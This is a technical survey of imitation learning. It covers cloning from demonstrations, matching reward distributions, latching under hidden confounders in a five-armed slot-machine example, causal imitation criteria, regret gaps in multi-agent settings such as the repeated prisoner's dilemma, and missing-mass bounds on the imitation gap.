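Their construction amounts to an expert that watches random digits and then answers yes or no. With ten possible digits and a horizon of seven, the expert sees six random digits one after another, and its actions don't affect them. It takes the same action at every step until the last, when it looks up its answer in an arbitrary list with one entry for each of the million possible six-digit sequences. Because the list is arbitrary, knowing the answer for 123456 doesn't help predict the answer for 123457.

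With S states and horizon H, this construction has (S − 1)^(H−1) possible sequences, because the process never enters one of the states in this case. Suppose the learner has one demonstration fewer than there are sequences, here 999,999. Any given sequence has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of being missing, because many others appear more than once. The learner can only guess what the expert does after a missing sequence. Lazzati and Metelli showed that for any learning method there is an expert of this type for which the probability of some trajectory event differs between copy and expert by at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18, on average over the demonstrations. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help. Each extra digit multiplies the required data by ten.

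The occupancy measure of the same expert is easy to learn. At the last step it involves only the final digit and the answer, so the table needs only ten rows there. With 10,000 recordings, each row gets about 1,000 visits, and the typical error in its estimated probability of a "yes" is at most 0.016. If the expert's rule were simple, such as "yes if the digits add up to an even number", adding one item to the state (whether the sum so far is odd or even) would allow an exact copy from few demonstrations.

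### Matching the distribution of total reward

Lazzati and Metelli wanted a copy whose total reward has the same distribution as the expert's, so that it takes similar risks. This requires more than matching averages but less than matching trajectories. A Markov policy can't always achieve it, as a three-step example shows. A worker receives 1 or 0 with equal probability, then arrives in the same state either way and can take another 1 or nothing. The expert takes the extra 1 only after receiving 0, so its total is always 1. A Markov policy must take the extra 1 with the same probability in both cases, so its total equals 1 only half the time, whatever that probability is, and is otherwise 0 or 2.

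The distance between two distributions of totals also needs a suitable definition. Under total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, totals of 2 and 2.001 count as completely different. Lazzati and Metelli gave every trajectory in the digit example a slightly different total, and matching the totals in total variation became as hard as matching the trajectories. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, so moving all the probability from 2 to 2.001 gives a distance of only 0.001.

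Their method, RS-BC, is tabular cloning with the reward earned so far added to the state and the step. They proved that a policy based on these three things can reproduce the expert's distribution of totals exactly, however complicated the expert's memory is. In the worker example, the policy takes the extra 1 if the total so far is 0 and declines it if the total is 1. The learner has to know the reward function, and must also round rewards to keep the table manageable. With 300 states, five actions and five steps, there could be about five trillion different totals before the last step. Rounding each reward, which lies between 0 and 1, to a multiple of 0.05 leaves at most 81. Rounding to multiples of θ adds at most Hθ to the distance.

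RS-BC does not match trajectories. If a left turn takes ten minutes longer, the time lost so far identifies the first turn, and the copy does not mix the two drivers' behaviour. If both turns take equally long, the copy still mixes their behaviour, but this does not affect the total time.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method in 50 random worlds with two states, two actions and five steps:

| Average Wasserstein distance from the expert's totals | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
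|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with memory: ordinary cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Expert with memory: RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Markov expert: ordinary cloning | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Markov expert: RS-BC | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

Ordinary cloning nearly stops improving when the expert has memory. When the expert is Markov, ordinary cloning does slightly better than RS-BC, whose extra rows only spread the data more thinly.

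The larger table also needs much more data in larger worlds. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC was still at 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, barely better than ordinary cloning at 0.174. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can use a second method, RS-KT, which estimates the distribution of totals from the demonstrations and then computes a policy whose totals match that distribution as closely as possible. The number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. However, the policy may earn those totals through quite different actions from the expert's, so it could do badly if the reward function were wrong.

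## An expert who sees something the learner does not

Adding history to the state fixed the clone of the two drivers. The learner could not see the coin toss that decided the first turn, but the toss had no effect on the streets. If a hidden variable affects both the expert's actions and how the environment responds, adding history can fail badly.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) posed a problem of this kind in *Shaking the foundations*, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) analysed a version with adjustable error rates in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. A slot machine has five arms, and one, chosen at random, is correct for the whole episode. Pulling it earns 1 and pulling any other arm earns 0. Nobody records these rewards, but after each pull a light shows plus if the arm was correct and minus if it was not, except that 10% of the time it shows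 the opposite sign. The expert knows the correct arm and always pulls it. The learner sees only the past pulls and the light's signals.

Suppose the learner has unlimited demonstrations and a table with a row for every history. In each demonstration the expert pulls the same arm every time, so every row whose history begins with arm 3 gives arm 3 probability 1. The row for the first pull gives each arm probability 1/5. The clone therefore picks its first arm at random and keeps pulling it, and that arm is the correct one in one episode in five. It earns 0.2 per pull on average, while the expert earns 1.

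The table has no gaps that could explain this. A clone stuck on arm 3 when that arm is wrong will often see the history "arm 3, minus, arm 3, minus". The expert also produces this history, in 1% of the episodes in which arm 3 is correct, because the light sometimes errs. The expert then pulls arm 3 again, which the table correctly records. Every row the clone uses accurately describes the expert, so more demonstrations would not change the clone's behaviour.

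### Two posteriors

After a few pulls, the learner could work out how likely each arm is to be the correct one. This is the posterior distribution over the hidden context. By Bayes' rule, each arm's share is proportional to its starting probability times the probability of the observed events if that arm were correct. Suppose the clone has pulled arm 3 once and seen a minus:

| If the correct arm is | Expert pulls arm 3 | Light shows minus after arm 3 | Posterior implied by cloning | Correct posterior |
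|---|---|---|---|---|
| arm 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.027 |
| any one of the others | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.243 |

Cloning in effect multiplies both columns of probabilities. That is right for predicting the expert, whose pull of arm 3 proves that arm 3 is correct. But here the learner pulled arm 3 by chance, so the pull is evidence of nothing, and the correct posterior uses only the light. For a longer history h, with pulls a₁, a₂, … and lights o₁, o₂, …, the two posteriors are

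cloning: p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · Π π_E(aᵢ | c) · P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

correct: p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · Π P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

where c is the correct arm, π_E is the expert's policy and Π multiplies over all past pulls. The only difference is the factor π_E(aᵢ | c). The table never calculates a posterior, but its action probabilities are those of a learner that uses the first formula.

Ortega and colleagues describe the error as confusing an observation with an intervention. In the demonstrations, plus follows a pull of arm 3 with probability 0.9, written P(plus | arm 3). If someone who doesn't know the correct arm pulls arm 3, the probability of plus is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, written P(plus | do(arm 3)). A learner that chooses each arm with its correct posterior probability is right on 31% of second pulls and approaches the expert as it gets more evidence from the light.

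### Where the proof of exactness fails

The proof for the fully recorded world relied on the expert and the clone having the same environment terms in a trajectory's probability. In the slot machine, these terms are the same only if the record includes the correct arm. If the record omits it, the policy terms still match exactly, but the environment terms differ. Each environment term is then the probability of plus given the recorded history and the latest pull. This probability is always 0.9 in the demonstrations, but when the clone acts, it is 0.26 on the first pull, and 0.12 on the second if the first showed minus.

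The clone's pulls have exactly the same distribution as the expert's, with one arm chosen at random and repeated, so each arm's expected number of pulls is the same too. But the reward depends on the hidden arm as well as the recorded pull, so equal occupancies no longer imply equal rewards.

Showing the learner the context later may not help. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that see the context when they act but lack it in the demonstrations. Suppose the recordings of the slot machine omitted the light. There are 120 ways to assign a different arm to each of the five contexts, and all of them give every arm a fifth of the pulls, so they fit the recordings equally well, although 44 of them never pull the correct arm. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume the expert is optimal and prove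 that, when the reward doesn't depend on the context, any policy in their set that matches the recorded occupancy is as good as the expert. If instead the context affects the reward but not the transitions, and its frequencies may have changed since the recording, the data can fit two policies equally well even though one is the best possible and the other the worst.

### Why a noisier expert is easier to copy

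Swamy and colleagues simulated the five-armed problem for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials, over a grid of error rates for the expert and the light. A learner that used the correct posterior matched the expert except when the light was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. A learner that used cloning's posterior matched the expert in one region of the grid and failed in another. The boundary between the regions was sharp, so a slight change in either error rate could make this learner fail.

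The clone moves on from a failing arm only if failed pulls lower the odds of that arm against the others. Suppose the expert errs 4% of the time and pulls each wrong arm 1% of the time. Under cloning, each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds of arm 3 against arm 4 by 0.96/0.01 = 96, while a failure divides them by only 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a failed pull makes the odds almost 11 times higher. If the expert errs 40% of the time, a pull multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.1 = 6, so a failed pull lowers them and the clone eventually moves on.

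The average change in the logarithm of the odds, which also allows for misleading lights and stray pulls, shows where a clone stuck on a wrong arm begins to leave it:

| Expert's error rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone leaves a wrong arm if the light's error rate is below | never leaves | 2.7% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 14% |

If the light is wrong 10% of the time, the clone escapes only when the expert errs on more than about 31% of its pulls. The odds grow or shrink exponentially, so over 2,000 pulls even a slight bias decides the outcome. Swamy and colleagues' related explanation is that a noisier expert tries more arms, so its trajectories overlap more with those of a learner that starts at random. But a clone that matches an expert with a 40% error rate is right only 60% of the time.

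In Ortega and colleagues' simulation, the expert had that 40% error rate and the outcome was misleading 25% of the time, well above the 14% limit. The learner treated its own pulls as evidence in three runs of 20 pulls each, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of them. In the three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions, it always settled on the correct arm. Six runs are too few to prove much, but the results agree with the calculation.

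This repetition of past actions, known as latching, also occurs in continuous control. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to copy an expert that knew the target speed. The learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. With 25 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, giving the learner a history of the last five steps made it perform worse, even though those steps contained clues to the target speed.

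### When a causal diagram permits imitation

A hidden variable that influences both the expert's action and the result is called a confounder. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate the problem with drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also uses.

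In the simplest version of the driving example, the recorded traffic Z and the tail light L are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The right action is to accelerate if Z and L are equal and to hold back otherwise. This rule is unrealistic, but it makes each variable useless without the other. The driver sees both, always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. The clone sees only Z. For either value of Z, the driver accelerates half the time, so the clone learns to accelerate with probability 0.5 and earns 0.5 on average, which is the best any rule based on Z alone can do.

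Zhang and colleagues' criterion for when imitation is possible uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The test deletes the arrows that leave the action, which removes the action's own effects, and then looks for a set of recorded variables, known before the action, that makes the action and the reward independent in the remaining diagram. Once the learner knows these variables, the expert's choice must give no further information about whatever else determines the reward. If such a set exists, copying the expert's action probabilities given those variables earns the expert's reward in every world that fits the diagram. If none exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success for any policy, but the probabilities in the recordings sometimes let the learner find a policy that succeeds. Suppose the recordings include a later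 event and, once it is known, the choice of policy gives no further information about the reward. The learner can sometimes calculate which policy makes that event as likely as it was under the expert, and that policy also earns the expert's reward.

The tail light fails the test because it influences both the driver and the reward, and no recorded variable blocks the connection this creates between them. If it influenced only the driver, cloning from Z would succeed. The two drivers' coin toss was harmless for the same reason.

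A learner can also sometimes copy an expert perfectly when it lacks one of the expert's senses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns that the learner can't hear. The positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner that sees all of them can copy the driver perfectly. Without side cameras to show the cars beside it, the learner's reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

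Extra information can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the left lane to the motorway recordings. That car responds to the same tail light and also to the weather, which is hidden and affects the reward. Since either could explain the braking, knowing about it creates a statistical link between the light and the weather. Under the criterion, the learner should therefore ignore the braking. A policy that did so almost reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards, at a distance of 0.002, compared with 0.294 for a clone that used everything.

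Kumor and colleagues extended the criterion to sequences of actions. Their method checks the last action first and works backwards, because a good later action can keep an earlier mistake from affecting the reward. The slot machine fails this kind of test at the first pull. The criterion demands an exact match, so this failure is consistent with the success of the learner with the correct posterior, which matches the expert only on average over a long episode.

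### The dispute over causal confusion

Latching also occurs when the record is complete. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts for a while, the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and the network learns to brake only when the light is on. Without a driver to press the pedal first, it never starts braking. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, drives well.

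De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, because the network treats an effect of braking as its cause. They reproduced the pattern in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the inputs. The resulting policies needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or failed altogether. In the video game Pong, the extra input improved predictions of held-out expert actions but lowered the score. In an earlier driving experiment they cite, access to the car's past positions improved prediction, but the car covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

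In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that these failures occur but reject confounding as the explanation. The supposed confounder in these tasks is the previous state and action, and both are recorded. When every variable is recorded, data is unlimited and the demonstrations cover all situations, cloning recovers the expert. The failures must therefore come from limited data or a limited model. Spencer and colleagues concede that an unrecorded confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

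In the tabular case, suppose the state records whether a pedestrian is in the road and whether the dashboard light is on, and the expert brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian. The row "pedestrian, light off" is visited whenever a pedestrian has just appeared, and the row "no pedestrian, light on" whenever one has just left. Once all four rows have been visited, the table is correct, and including the light in the state does no harm.

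A limited model may still rely on the light. If pedestrians stay for 50 steps and then disappear for 50, the light agrees with the expert's action on 98 steps out of 100. A network that recognises pedestrians only 95% of the time will predict better by relying on the light, and will then drive badly. De Haan and colleagues explain why the network makes this mistake, but Spencer and colleagues are right about its origin. The difference matters in practice because better pedestrian recognition or more examples of the moment when braking starts could fix the driving network, while no amount of either would help the clone at the slot machine.

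The coverage condition is hard to meet, though. If the demonstrations never include a pedestrian with the light off, even a perfect table has no data for the situation where braking should begin.

### Repairs and their assumptions

For the slot machine, the most direct fix is interactive imitation. The learner pulls its own arms during training, and after each history the expert names the arm it would have pulled. After "arm 3, minus", the expert names arm 3 in 2.7% of episodes and each other arm in 24.3%, so minimizing the log loss on these answers produces the correct posterior. Swamy and colleagues proved that such a learner can approach the expert's average reward in long episodes, provided that the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes do no lasting damage. The same result holds for a learner that cannot ask an expert but can try out its policy and compare the results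 with the demonstrations. In that comparison, the clone's lights would show plus 26% of the time, compared with 90% in the demonstrations.

Demonstrations alone can't provide this repair. A second machine could have a light that behaves the same way for the correct arm but always shows plus for a wrong one. The expert never pulls a wrong arm, so both machines produce identical demonstrations. Yet a minus is a reason to switch arms on the first machine and a reason to stay on the second, because only the correct arm can show one there. Ortega and colleagues point out more generally that a learner without access to the expert needs assumptions about the hidden variable, even if the data contain every possible sequence of events.

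When the troublesome variable is in the record, the task is to find it and remove it from the inputs. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then choose the subset by asking the expert about states where the candidate subsets lead to different actions, or by scoring trial runs. On two simple control tasks, choosing the subset took only tens of trial runs. The method assumes that each input stands for a separate feature of the world, and it did worse when they scrambled the inputs together. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither an expert to question nor a reward. It uses control over the starting state to decide which inputs to hide, and the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert.

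Another group of repairs works from fixed recordings and targets noise that even the expert can't see. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline pricing as an example. The expert knows about holidays and events that the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs also move the recorded prices, but the expert doesn't know these costs when choosing a profit margin. The recorded action is then

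recorded action = expert's intended action + noise

and because the noise also affects the recorded state, a clone mistakes part of it for the expert's intention.

One solution is to use an instrumental variable, which helps predict the current state, is unrelated to the current noise, and affects the action only through the state. If noise from k or more steps ago is unrelated to the current noise, the history up to that point can serve as the instrument. Across occasions with the same older history, the noise averages to zero, so the average recorded action equals the average intended one. The method learns to generate the most recent k steps from the older history, then fits a policy to the generated histories.

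In simulated ticket pricing, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, ordinary cloning did about as well as a random policy, even with access to the history. The new method came closest to the expert, although its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer and the usable history became older. It assumes that the noise adds to the action and that the user knows an upper limit for k, which the user generally can't confirm from the data. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) address part of this difficulty in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* with a test for whether a candidate instrument is valid.

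Removing the noise does not prevent latching. Without noise, Shao and colleagues' target is the expert's average action given the history, the same quantity that cloning with history estimates. Their learner would therefore also repeat its first arm at the slot machine. Their bound on the imitation gap allows for this because it includes a term for how uncertain the hidden context remains given the history, and more demonstrations don't shrink that term.

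Causal diagrams have been hard to use on long tasks because the set of variables to check grows with every step. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, check only a fixed window of recent steps. This is valid if influences fade within the window and the diagram has the same structure at every step. The method also requires knowing the diagram. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot moves through a maze while a hidden wind pushes it and disturbs its compass. The method removes the compass from the inputs because it is linked to the expert's turns but has no effect on them or on the robot's progress.

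Cloning fell short of the expert even with the right inputs. With the compass removed, it reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps, 71.2% in one that took about 700, and 30.8% in one that took more than 1,000. The longest maze also had a humanoid robot, which is harder to control. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that carry the robot away from the demonstrated paths. Their own methods use the same inputs but also let the learner practise in the maze, and averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all their tasks.

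## Other agents who react to the copy

The hidden wind in the robot maze blows the same way whoever controls the robot, but other people and programs may change their behaviour when a copy replaces the expert. Some may do so to take advantage of it.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both experts cooperate until someone defects and then defect in every later round, a strategy called grim trigger. The state records whether anyone has defected yet, so both experts are Markov and the record holds everything they use.

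Neither expert ever defects first, so every recorded game consists of ten rounds of mutual cooperation. The table's row for "no defection yet" is exactly right, and its row for "someone has defected" stays empty however many games the learner sees. Against an expert or another copy, the copy plays exactly as the expert did. The empty row matters only when the copy meets an opponent who defects:

| Copy's rule after a defection | Total for an opponent who always defects | Gain over cooperating (30) |
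|---|---|---|
| Defect, as the expert would | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | −16 |
| Cooperate with probability 1/2 | 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 on average | 2 |
| Cooperate | 10 × 5 = 50 | 20 |

All three copies fit the recordings perfectly. The opponent is part of the copy's environment, so a new opponent violates the condition that the transition probabilities stay the same.

In the ten-round game, a defection in the last round goes unpunished, so a player can earn 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 even against the real expert. The rest of this section therefore uses a version that continues with probability 0.9 after each round. These games last ten rounds on average, the totals in the table become expected totals with the same values, and no opponent can gain by defecting against the expert.

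### Equal value and unequal incentives

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that coincide when there is only one agent, closing the value gap and closing the regret gap. It considers a mediator that recommends actions to a group, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers and learns from an earlier version of itself. The value gap is the most that any agent loses if everyone follows the copy's recommendations instead of the expert's. The regret of a set of recommendations is the most that any agent can gain by deviating while the others follow them. The regret gap is the copy's regret minus the expert's.

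If the regret is zero, no player can gain by deviating, and the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. If the players also choose their actions independently, this is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. For independent players, much of the literature calls the possible gain from deviating the exploitability or the Nash gap.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the value gap of the always-cooperating copy is 0. Its regret is 20 and the expert's is 0, so the regret gap is 20. Tang and colleagues split a deviator's gain into three parts, which for the defector are

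50 − 30 = (50 − 14) + (14 − 30) + (30 − 30) = 36 − 16 + 0

The first bracket compares the copy with the expert when both face the same defector, and it depends on what the expert would do in states that never appear in the recordings. The middle bracket is the defector's gain against the real expert, which the learner can't influence. The last bracket is the ordinary value gap, which cloning can make small.

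Tang and colleagues proved that a copy can match the experts' occupancy measure exactly and still have a regret gap that grows linearly with the horizon. The regret gap grows the same way in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against the always-cooperating copy gains 2 per round. Conversely, if the regret gap is zero for every reward function and every deviation, the value gap is also zero.

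Matching value is enough if the other agents never respond strategically, as with drivers who follow every recommendation. The number of agents using the copy also matters. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026), which studies very large populations, distinguishes a single agent using the copy among experts from a whole population using it. A lone always-cooperating copy among grim-trigger experts earns 30, the same as they do, but if everyone else uses that copy, a single defector can earn 50.

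### Coverage of every state, or an expert to ask

Tang and colleagues first assume that every state receives at least a share β of the experts' visits. If ε is the copy's average error over those visits, the regret gap of joint cloning is then at most of order εuH/β. Here u limits how much a single action can change any player's expected total while the expert guides the others. The bound is divided by β because the average error can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the error in the rarest state could be 0.1, and a deviator may be able to spend nearly the whole game there. Tang and colleagues constructed a game in which the regret gap is of order εuH/β.

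The MALICE method removes the factor 1/β by giving more weight to recorded states that a deviation would make common. It still needs the experts to visit every state, because it cannot reweight states that were never recorded. A second method, BLADES, drops this coverage assumption but needs interactive imitation, in which it simulates the deviations and asks the expert what it would recommend in the resulting states. Both methods go through every possible deviation in turn, and with only two actions and ten states, a player has about a million ways to respond to the recommendations.

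When two copies play each other, their games already match the demonstrations perfectly. Trying out the policy and comparing the results with the demonstrations therefore shows no errors to correct, although the same method could repair the clone at the slot machine.

### The deviation coefficient

The experts need to visit only the states that a profitable deviation could reach. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, used this idea to bound the number of demonstrations needed. Their main results concern two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and an appendix extends them to other games.

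Call the experts' policies μ and ν, and their copies μ̂ and ν̂. The deviation coefficient is

C = max d(s; μ\*, ν) / d(s; μ, ν) + max d(s; μ, ν\*) / d(s; μ, ν)

where d(s; ·, ·) is the share of discounted visits that a pair of policies pays to state s, μ\* is a best response to the copy ν̂, and ν\* is a best response to the copy μ̂. Each maximum runs over all states and all such best responses. The deviator chooses its policy to exploit the copy, but the formula counts the states it would visit against the real expert.

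With N recorded trajectories, S states and at most A actions per player, cloning's Nash gap is, with high probability, at most of order

C / (1 − γ)² · √(S · A / N)

apart from logarithmic factors. In the prisoner's dilemma, a permanent defector who meets a real expert spends 90% of the visits in "someone has defected". The experts spend none there, so the ratio is 0.9/0 and the coefficient is infinite.

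Suppose instead that 1% of all games began with a defection already on the record. The experts would then spend 1% of their visits in that state and the defector about 90%, a ratio of about 90. Because N is under a square root, the bound would require about 8,100 times as many recordings as with a ratio of 1. But the grim-trigger expert is deterministic, so one such recording would fill the row. The bound also has to cover experts who randomize, and many zero-sum games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium without randomization.

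Freihaut and colleagues proved that when the coefficient is infinite, for any method that learns from recordings alone there is a game in which the Nash gap stays above a fixed level, even with unlimited demonstrations and known transition probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitator can't tell from the rules of the game how the expert responds to defection. Knowing the payoffs, which an imitator doesn't see, would narrow down the possible responses, because mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the response is harsh enough. For example, if a player responds to any defection by cooperating with some fixed probability from then on, that probability can be at most 4/9.

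This left open which deviations the recordings must cover. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, proved that covering best responses to the real expert isn't enough. If it were, the recordings in the prisoner's dilemma would be sufficient, because a best response to the real grim-trigger expert never defects, so it visits only recorded states and its ratio is 1. In the paper's three-state game, player 2 decides whether to enter a state where the players face a variant of matching pennies that favours player 1. Entering is a mistake against the expert, so it never appears in the recordings. The copy of player 1 therefore has no recorded play to copy in that state, which can make entering profitable for player 2.

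The coefficient must therefore be finite for every policy the copy might learn. Its largest value, C_max, determines how hard the problem is without access to the experts. To reach a Nash gap of ε, every method needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations in some games, and cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε², times factors for the size of the game. So no method that uses the same demonstrations can do much better than cloning.

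Such conditions are hard to check in practice. Offline game learning has a similar condition, which requires the data to cover one player's departures from an equilibrium. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) criticises that condition as circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are sufficient to find it. In imitation the experts play the equilibrium, but the recordings show only part of their policies. Freihaut and colleagues acknowledge that C_max is difficult to calculate even for a small grid.

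### Asking the experts about deviations

Being able to query the experts removes the dependence on the coefficient. MURMAIL, from the first of these two papers, repeatedly trains an opponent to seek out the states where the copy and the expert disagree most, and asks the expert how to act there. MAIL-WARM, from the second, first trains explorers to reach every state they can while the other player follows the expert's policy. It then records the expert's actions along those routes and clones them. Halving the target Nash gap multiplies the upper bound on the number of queries needed by 256 for MURMAIL and by 4 for MAIL-WARM.

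Freihaut and colleagues compared the methods in a game where two players race to the corner of a three-by-three grid. Cloning's exploitability levelled off, while both interactive methods became steadily less exploitable with more questions. Recordings from a mixture of several equilibria covered more states, and with them cloning's exploitability still levelled off, but at a lower value.

Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, applied the same approach to neural networks. The networks learned from a perfect solver to play Connect4 as the first player, who can force a win. Against an opponent optimised to beat it, the plain clone won no games, while the interactive learner won 21%. Against the noisiest version of the solver, the clone won 54% and the interactive learner 97%. The clones weren't exact copies, so ordinary prediction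 errors may explain part of the difference.

Sharing information between states can also fill gaps in the recordings. On the small grid, cloning with a table fitted the recordings perfectly but remained exploitable, while cloning with features from a linear neural network reduced the Nash gap to zero. Viano and colleagues explain that the features made unseen states resemble recorded ones in the right way. But resemblance can also mislead a learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that treats the unseen state like the recorded one will cooperate after a defection, which is the best outcome for the defector.

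### When a small copying error is enough

Bergerault and colleagues asked when a small copying error guarantees a small Nash gap. If the experts visit every state, then by the uniqueness theorem, a copy with the same state-action occupancy measure is the experts' equilibrium. Matching only how often the players visit each state is not enough, even then. In one of their games, a copy that visits each state as often as the experts do earns −1 per step, while the experts average 2/3.

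When a copy is imperfect, computing the smallest Nash gap that any policy with a given occupancy error could have is PPAD-hard, as Bergerault and colleagues proved. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The result holds even for a one-round game with known payoffs. It applies to games in general, so it does not rule out useful upper limits for particular kinds of game.

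They derived one such limit for experts with dominant strategies, meaning that each expert's policy is a best response to whatever the other players do. With n players, the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the cloning error averaged over the experts' visits. For two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.4, in a game where the gap could be as large as 20. The guarantee holds even if the experts don't visit every state, because each expert's policy is already a best response, so a player gains nothing by leading the copy into unfamiliar states.

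Few repeated games satisfy this condition. Grim trigger is not dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, because it earns 30 against a player who always cooperates, while constant defection earns 50. Constant defection isn't dominant either, since it earns only 14 against grim trigger.

A weaker condition limits how much best responses change when the other players' policies change slightly. Suppose a cloning error of ε can shift a player's best response by at most δ(ε), measured in the states the experts visit. The Nash gap is then at most (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)². Dominant strategies are the case where δ is always 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, δ has its largest possible value, 2, however small ε is, because the always-cooperating copy has no cloning error, yet the best response to it switches from cooperation to defection in the first round.

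Full coverage doesn't prevent such jumps. Bergerault and colleagues constructed a game in which the experts visit every state, but reach one of them only after a long chain of others. A mistake in that state adds almost nothing to the average cloning error but completely changes the other player's best response. They suggest that adding a reward for randomness to the game would make best responses change more gradually.

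## Too few demonstrations to show every state

A small set of demonstrations also leaves rows empty for states that the expert rarely enters. More recordings would fill these rows, whereas no number of recordings could fill the empty row in the prisoner's dilemma. Without them, the learner has to guess what the expert would do in those states.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much reward the guessing loses. Their table has a separate row for each state at each step, because they allow the expert, the transitions and the rewards to change during an episode. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

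### Missing mass

If the expert is deterministic, one visit fills a row correctly, so the clone can err only in a state that no demonstration reached at that step. The missing mass is the probability that the expert's next visit falls on such a state. The clone's error rate on the expert's visits is therefore at most the missing mass, and lower if the clone guesses correctly in some of these states.

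Suppose the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability p. All N demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so on average the state contributes p(1 − p)ᴺ to the missing mass. A common state contributes little because it almost certainly appears in the data, and a very rare one contributes little because the expert hardly ever needs it. The contribution is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is just under 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up S states gives

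expected missing mass ≤ S/(eN) ≈ 0.37 · S/N

Rajaraman and colleagues use the slightly larger constant 4/9. The bound holds no matter how the expert divides its visits among the states, and it doesn't depend on the number of actions.

To turn this into a loss of reward, imagine the clone and the expert starting in the same state and having the same luck with the transitions. They stay together until the clone first chooses a different action. The probability that this happens at step t is at most the missing mass at that step, and the clone can then lose at most the reward of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the steps gives

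expected imitation gap ≤ S/(eN) · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = S · H(H + 1)/(2eN)

which is of order SH²/N. One factor H counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil. To keep the same guarantee for episodes twice as long, the learner needs about four times as many demonstrations.

### A world that reaches the bound

Rajaraman and colleagues also constructed a world in which no method can do better by more than a constant factor. A version with 12 states has ten rare states, one common state and a trap. Each episode starts in any given rare state with probability 1/1000, and otherwise in the common state. Of the two actions, the expert's earns 1 and draws the next state afresh from the same distribution. The other earns nothing and leads to the trap, which has no reward and no exit. The expert therefore earns 100 in 100 steps.

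With 999 demonstrations, a given rare state is absent at a given step with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.37. The missing mass is ten times 0.37/1000, or 0.37%. If the clone chooses its action by coin toss in unseen states, it makes a mistake on 0.18% of its steps before it falls into the trap. Over 100 steps, however, it has a 17% chance of falling in, and on average it scores 8.75 less than the expert's 100.

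A different way of filling the empty rows would not help. In the proof, the expert's action is drawn at random, independently for each state and step, so the filled rows contain no information about the empty ones. The demonstrations also don't show which action leads to the trap from an unseen state. With two actions, any guess is right half the time, and with more actions it is right less often.

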